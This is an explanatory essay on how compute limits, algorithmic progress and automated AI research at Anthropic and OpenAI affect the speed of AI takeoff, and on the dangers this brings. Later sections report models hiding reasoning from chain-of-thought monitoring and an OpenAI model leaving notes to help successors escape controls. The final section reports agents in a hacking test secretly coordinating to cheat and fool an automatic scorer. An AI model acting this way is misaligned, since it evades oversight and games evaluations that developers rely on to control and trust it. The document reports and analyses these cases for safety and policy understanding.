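A limit on training compute does not directly stop developers from finding better methods. How much it slows AI progress therefore depends on how much of that progress comes from compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To find out what compute contributes by itself, the researchers compared models within three families of Meta's Llama series. The models in a family use the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. The researchers then fitted the equation

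C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by about 0.3 a year among frontier models. So even with training compute fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the usual pace. Equivalently, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

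The full range around that figure ran from a factor of one to a factor of fifty. Two of the families implied factors of four and five, and the third implied twenty.

The central figure gives a rough answer to Stein-Perlman's thought experiment. Five years of better methods are worth about 1.5 units, so a 2018 model with GPT-4's compute would have been far weaker than GPT-4, by more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Compute alone is therefore not enough to catch up after a pause, and the amount of catch-up depends heavily on whether research on methods stops during the pause.

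On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that as AI takes over more algorithmic research, progress may keep accelerating even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

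Suppose a government holds training compute fixed for a year and restricts nothing else. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, capability still rises by 0.3 units instead of 0.55, so the limit prevents a little less than half of the year's progress. If the government then lifts the limit and developers have four times as much compute ready, their next models gain another 0.168 × ln(4), or about 0.23 units, which is five months of ordinary progress in one step. Such a limit slows AI less than a full pause does, and most of the progress it prevents still arrives when it is lifted.

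The true figures for a freeze may be somewhat lower, because some methods work better with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the old scale, the new methods might have been only 2.5 times as efficient, and this is the relevant figure during a freeze. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

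Better methods also make a fixed compute limit easier to get around. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after. The limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering equally capable models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it had called a starting point when it supported California's AI law SB 53. According to McCandlish, relying on the higher threshold alone meant that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

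*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, one proposal for such an agreement, would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, clusters small enough to escape inspection could still be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's description covered only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. That would give inspectors some time, though not much if efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate.

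A limit that covers only pretraining would miss even more. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Another report from IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, cites figures from Kaplan's article showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

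Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a limit on all training compute would hold back some of these gains. Pretraining has also become more important again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Researchers also need compute to test new methods, so a limit on all the compute a company uses for research would slow algorithmic progress. A limit on the size of individual training runs would slow it much less.

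### Limits that could backfire

Restricting research on methods while chip spending continues could cause the opposite problem. A simple model from the 2023 debate over pausing AI treats capability as the sum of three quantities, each on a logarithmic scale: money invested, computation per dollar, and capability per unit of computation. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. If better methods have contributed less by then, money and hardware must have contributed more, leaving more improvements in methods for AI researchers to find. They could find these quickly because they wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

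More investment also means bigger clusters, and a cluster that has just trained a model can run many copies of it. By one reader's estimate, GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so its training cluster could have run more than a thousand copies. The 2023 model assumes that a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies. If the copies can do AI research, takeoff begins with a much larger workforce.

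In one test of the model, developers used up the room for extra investment three times as fast before takeoff. This raised the peak speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, or from 24 to 52 when the model included the additional copies. The model's creator chose several inputs more or less arbitrarily and stressed that only the relative changes mattered, so these speeds are not forecasts.

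One critic objected that the model holds the room for extra investment fixed, when world spending on AI chips was doubling every couple of years. This favors investing early, because the investment overhang would then have less time to grow. Another critic noted that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is controlling it. Both objections are fair, but there is still reason to worry about a pause that stops researchers and lets chips accumulate. Gan notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

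### A speed limit instead of a stop

A permanent limit on growth would avoid the sudden restart. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) proposed that humanity hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. Nardo modeled the target on the goal of limiting global warming to 2°C, a single number that a movement could rally around. At the limit, training runs would grow by about 58 percent a year, doubling every 18 months and growing a millionfold in 30 years. At the recent pace of about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the same growth would take ten years.

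According to a comment on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, training compute grew at about this rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the modern AI boom. The commenters' main concern was overhang. One wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the power of chips doubles every two years. Under a slower limit, the power of ordinary computers would increasingly exceed what the largest permitted training run could use, and someone could rush ahead by breaking the rule. Nardo's target meets this condition because it lets training compute double every 18 months.

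But Moore's law doesn't account for growth in the number of chips that AI companies buy. If a company's stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, as OpenAI's was doing, and the compute used in its training runs grows by 58 percent a year, the ratio of the first to the second increases about fivefold in five years. The target would then create an overhang, and its safety would depend on enforcement. Another commenter accepted this, arguing that it might be easier to stop people from exploiting an overhang than to solve the alignment problem in a very short time.

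The target also does not limit improvements in methods. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, these would add about 0.3 units of capability a year and the permitted growth in compute about 0.08, for a total of about 0.38, compared with 0.55 at the usual pace. AI would therefore still improve at about two thirds of its usual speed, even though training runs would grow at a third of their recent rate in orders of magnitude.

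## How does automating AI research speed up takeoff, and how far has it gone?

AI does a growing share of the work of finding better AI methods, so the pace of algorithmic progress increasingly depends on how good AI already is. Whether this makes takeoff fast depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee training, while researchers choose experiments and interpret the results.

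Suppose a researcher thinks of a way to train models with less compute. An engineer codes the idea and tests it on a small model, and if the results look good, the team tries it on a larger one. The developer later uses the method, along with many others, in a full training run. The new model can do more of this research without help. If it also needs less compute to run, the developer can run more copies on the same chips, and those copies test the next ideas faster.

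While people still do some of the steps, those steps limit the gain. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI cuts that to zero, a project still takes half as long as before, so the team works at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it: human code review became a bottleneck once engineers were producing much more code. The loop therefore gets much stronger near the end of automation, when AI takes over the last steps that had to wait for a person.

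### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

Whether the extra AI labor outweighs the growing difficulty of finding good ideas depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer gets from the same chips. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far, by people and by AI. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

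Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. To double efficiency once more, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month. The time a doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the previous one took, is therefore

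2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling comes faster than the last if r is above 1 and more slowly if r is below 1. The table shows what happens over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, if the first takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 29 months | 12.3 years |
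| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 8 days | 1.7 years |

A modest error in r can thus change the forecast from a takeoff that speeds up to one that slows down. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from evidence on how quickly research has improved AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning r could be above 1. Their evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research, and r may not stay constant. It would presumably fall as software approached the best performance possible on a given set of chips.

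Automation can speed up takeoff even if r is below 1. When AI replaces human researchers, the amount of research done per month may jump, and efficiency then rises much faster than before, though the gains slow later. Developers also keep adding chips, which the formula leaves out.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that automated researchers would still need compute for their experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before might produce good ideas faster than it could test them. People have argued hotly about this, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes.

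Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has suggested a rough formula for how much compute matters. Thomas Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) gives it as

research speed = (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45,

where labor is how much faster the researchers work and compute is how much more of it they have. With compute fixed, doubling the labor makes research only 46 percent faster. Putting this into the loop changes the exponent from 1/r − 1 to 1/r − 0.55, so r would have to exceed about 1.8 for each doubling to come sooner than the last. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 22 percent longer than the one before, where the simpler calculation had it taking 11 percent less time.

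Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the compute term in Greenblatt's formula doubles along with the labor term. The condition for acceleration then goes back to r > 1. Another objection is that training a model from scratch takes months, which would limit how short each turn of the loop can be. Eth and Davidson respond that a developer can use some of its efficiency gains to finish training runs sooner.

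The reply that experiments can use less compute works well for small tests, but less well for tests that have to be about as large as a real training run. A full-size run needs the same chips however good the methods are, so better methods don't increase the number of full-size tests. How much this matters depends on how often results from small models hold for large ones, and they don't always. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude agents that did very well on a safety research problem with small models, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

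In practice, compute is growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI. A shortage of chips for experiments would therefore weaken the feedback loop most if takeoff were too fast for new chips to arrive in time.

### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Kwa, the figure was 2.5 times the 2024 level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

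Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its other tests are better evidence of which parts of research AI can do. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result is no reason to expect a real training run to get 52 times faster. Still, in a year Claude went from useful to far better than people at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

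The agents that worked on the safety problem did more of the research themselves. They had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

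Judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, these results don't show that the models are close to human research taste. In another 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

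In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it didn't reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

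The 26 percent is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly give a speed-up. If the tasks that Claude leads had once taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, the company could go at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain has to come mostly from work that people and Claude do together, and the index doesn't measure how much faster that work goes.

### Asking researchers how much faster they are

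In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be as happy with no AI and a staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking, as it is with its AI. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

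METR has found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In its trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR reported in February 2026 that newer models do make programmers faster, but by then the trial method had become unreliable because some programmers declined to take part or withheld some of their work. Technical workers METR surveyed that spring reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

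These problems were behind METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which used a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. METR replied in May that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR also said that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still recommended a larger sample and finer answer options. It also kept a more basic objection, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

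### From lines of code to research

Kwa, who works at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code instead of from people's impressions. (Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.) He wanted to know the researcher uplift, the factor by which AI increases a researcher's total output. In the simplest version of his model, output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing:

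output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β).

If AI multiplies code output by M but doesn't help with researchers' other work, the uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time they spent coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

This version makes a particular assumption about how well extra code makes up for a lack of other work. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that code and other work are like left and right shoes, so more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. A high σ means that one can largely replace the other. Kwa found that the choice hardly matters:

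| σ | How much AI must have sped up coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.91 |

If code is of little use by itself, researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, AI must have made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4 (e²), which is close to Anthropic's figure.

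The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of time researchers had spent coding. Kwa kept it at one half for simplicity but acknowledged substantial uncertainty about it. The uplift would be 2 if the share were a third and 4.3 if it were 70 percent.

The other big assumption is that a line of code today is worth as much as a line in 2024. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that figure comes from only ten people. Correcting for this as well lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, and some may be coding more because it has become fun. In the other direction, the model leaves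 out AI's help with anything except code. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

An uplift of 2.5 makes AI research only about 1.66 times as fast on Greenblatt's formula, because research also needs compute. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that its acceleration was "well short of" a doubling even though its engineers were merging several times as much code.

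### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Both the surveys and the code counts use what people do to estimate how much faster AI is improving. METR could also measure the improvement itself. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and on November 5 published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes much of it, they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and records of the company's spending on running agents. They also interviewed key staff about 15 times. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models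 for free, mostly to analyze the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the researchers on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would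 make the recent rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Part of the result comes from a few unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026. With the unreleased models on the graph, the data no longer fit a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and the old rate otherwise. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue for that reading. The unreleased models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

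The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can score. METR was less sure about messier work, where success is hard to define and AI may be improving more slowly. This is a serious limitation because choosing a research direction, the part of the loop where people still contribute most, is messy work. METR also thought that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

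### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress whether people or AI find them. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

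If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Assuming that capability rises in step with research speed, Greenblatt's formula converts this to a researcher uplift of about 2.9, a little above Kwa's central estimate from the code written several months earlier. The two estimates rely on different data, so it is encouraging that they are close, but both could be wrong and the formula is only a rough guess.

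By the same check, the staff's own estimates look too high. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research almost four times as fast, well above anything METR measured. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

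The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap". Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

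Anthropic and METR differed over how to describe the summer's results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the document's private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, so the two organizations differ less than the redactions might suggest.

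### Will it keep speeding up?

A doubling in a year shows that AI can make research much faster, but it isn't enough to calculate r. Compute was growing throughout, and people were still directing the work, so Anthropic was not yet in the situation the formula describes. Staff told METR that AI was helping mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

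METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the following 12 months, including a shortage of compute for experiments, and found no evidence of a major bottleneck. This is the most direct evidence so far against the objection that experiments will slow the loop, but it is also some of the hardest to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and said it was not confident in its final answer.

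Forecasts based on these numbers are correspondingly unreliable. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so at least one well-informed forecast was too low. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That extrapolation relies on less than a year of rapid change at one company and assumes that choosing research directions will be no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

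## What are the dangers of building fast-takeoff capabilities?

Fast-takeoff capabilities are abilities that speed up AI development itself, above all the ability to do AI research. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson explained why they worried him. He thought that once AI could do all of an AI company's research, software progress (every improvement except those from extra compute) might become ten times as fast. Training algorithms had been gaining about 0.4 orders of magnitude in efficiency each year, so at ten times that pace they would become 10,000 times as efficient in one year. Davidson compared this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4. The jump would start from AI that already matched the best human researchers.

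Davidson called this a real possibility but did not predict it. Most of the dangers would also exist in a slower takeoff, but people would have more time to deal with them.

### Safety research falls behind

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. They cannot list its dangerous abilities in advance, because those abilities emerge from general training that wasn't designed to produce them. If a company needs six months to find and fix the problems in one model, and AI progress becomes ten times as fast, then by the time it finishes, its newest model will be ahead of that one by five years of progress at today's pace.

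Methods that worked on earlier models may also fail during those months. Davidson expected new alignment problems to appear around the time AI could automate research, because people would no longer be able to judge its work. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes an early case at OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. OpenAI's main check on alignment is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The company avoids training that text directly, so that models have no incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to train. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, but says OpenAI can rely on it less and less.

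### People lose track of how models are made

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, which is too much for people to read in full. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 per billion. People could review the blocked decisions, but they have to trust the monitors on the rest.

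When human review holds up the work, a company can wait for its reviewers or let AI approve more of the changes. Competition favors letting AI approve more. One employee quoted by Anthropic said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

If people don't understand how AI built a model, they may also miss faults that the model inherited. Davidson worried that a slightly misaligned AI might sabotage the development process so that its successors are misaligned too. Anthropic describes how this could happen without any plan, if the rare misbehavior in today's models becomes more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, mentions a possible early sign. An OpenAI model reportedly left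 notes to help future models escape the company's controls, although the contents of the notes are still unclear.

### The best models stay inside the company

AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to a shorter version of the Institute for Progress argument on the blog Noahpinion. If the delay stayed at two months while progress became ten times as fast, the public would be behind by 20 months of progress at today's pace. Governments would be too, unless companies gave them access. METR could measure the recent acceleration at Anthropic as well as it did only because the company let it see unreleased models.

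A wide gap would give a lot of power to whoever controls the internal models. Davidson's example was a company with enough compute to run 30 million AI workers. If those workers became ten times more efficient to run, the company could run 300 million without new chips, which he put at about the size of the US workforce. Such a company might be able to carry out a coup in a large country. Davidson thought this was a strong reason for outside oversight, even for people who don't worry about alignment, because the danger is greatest if the company's AI does exactly what its owners want.

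Fist and colleagues also consider smaller advantages, such as being better at hacking or persuasion. They call these risks speculative, but point out that companies have abused great power before. One of their examples is the United Fruit Company, which they say orchestrated a coup in Guatemala in the 1950s.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard drew a different conclusion from the same danger. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a leading company that wants to slow AI down should bar its own researchers from using its best model for frontier research, while giving everyone else access to it. Howard would rather open up recursive self-improvement than slow it. Wider access reduces the concentration of power, but it gives the same abilities to people who may be less careful.

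### Theft and copying

A careful company can lose control of the pace of AI development if someone steals its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The thief gets an automated researcher without developing one, and can use it to build a better model. The thief can run only as many copies as its chips allow, so a small criminal group would gain much less than a government with large data centers.

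Davidson argued that the mere possibility of theft could also give companies a reason to hurry. If one had poor security, its rivals would have to expect that somebody reckless might soon have its model. Companies would also find it hard to tell how fast their rivals were progressing. In 2023 Anthropic could estimate how much compute OpenAI was going to get, and from that roughly how capable its models would be, but it would have no comparable way to see a burst of software progress. A company might therefore speed up because it suspected a rival of doing so, even if the rival was being cautious.

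A developer can reproduce a stronger model's capabilities without a break-in, either by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation, or by finding the same methods independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking ability of the models the company was testing in July. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

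### Doubts about the size of the danger

Fist and colleagues are not convinced that automation will speed up AI so dramatically. They think even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend if compute runs short or new ideas become harder to find. Training data could also become a limit. And models might keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messy real-world work. When Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration.

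Three months later, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. This is evidence that automation has some effect, but much weaker evidence about messy work.

Fist and colleagues find the arguments about severe harm plausible but hard to test. Their worst cases assume that jumps like the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity arrive every week or even every day. Progress could be much faster than it is now and still fall well short of that pace. They conclude that the US should prepare, mainly with measures that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small.

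### Davidson's warning signs

Davidson proposed that companies watch for two signs, and that they pause if they see either one before they have protections in place.

One sign is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that a company makes as much progress in under 18 months as it would have made in three years at the 2020–2023 rate. The other is that AI can complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. Davidson expected a gradual acceleration, which would show up in measurements of the pace. He added the second sign in case a new model suddenly automated most of the work before anyone could measure a trend.

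The doubling has probably happened at Anthropic, although METR didn't measure quite the same thing. It measured total progress, including the part due to compute, and compared it with 2024 and 2025. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, so the whole increase has to come from software. Suppose software and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, which is roughly what Davidson guessed for the years before his talk:

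earlier pace = 0.5 (compute) + 0.5 (software) = 1

current pace = 0.5 (compute) + 1.5 (software) = 2.

A company would then make software progress three times as fast as before. If AI caused only 80 percent of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made software progress 2.6 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, where total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software progress is 1.6 times as fast and the sign has not appeared. Software progress may also have been slower or faster in 2020–2023 than in METR's comparison period.

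METR's Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

AI has come only part of the way to the autonomy that Davidson described. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still direct its work. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning still made up a minimal part of the output of OpenAI's agents.

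By Davidson's rule, one sign would be enough to require a pause at any company without these protections:

| Protection | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| A respected outside body approves very high-stakes decisions | Each company knows that its rivals cannot secretly race ahead |
| Security that can keep out a government's hackers | Nobody can steal the model and advance recklessly |
| Alignment training, isolation and monitoring | AI cannot corrupt the development of its successors |
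| A commitment to use plentiful AI labor to reduce risk | Safety work shares in the speed-up |
| Better measurement of software progress | The company sees further acceleration coming |
| A published speed limit | Outsiders can criticize how fast the company thinks it can safely go |

Companies have done the most on measurement. Anthropic has agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, check its practices and report incidents, but Davidson wanted companies to need an outside body's approval. In August, Fist and colleagues were still asking US agencies to establish agreed security guidelines for model weights. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

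### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of models escaping their developer's control came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have so that it could see what the models were capable of. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

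OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the expected answers within hours, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent coordinated much of the work by handing out assignments.

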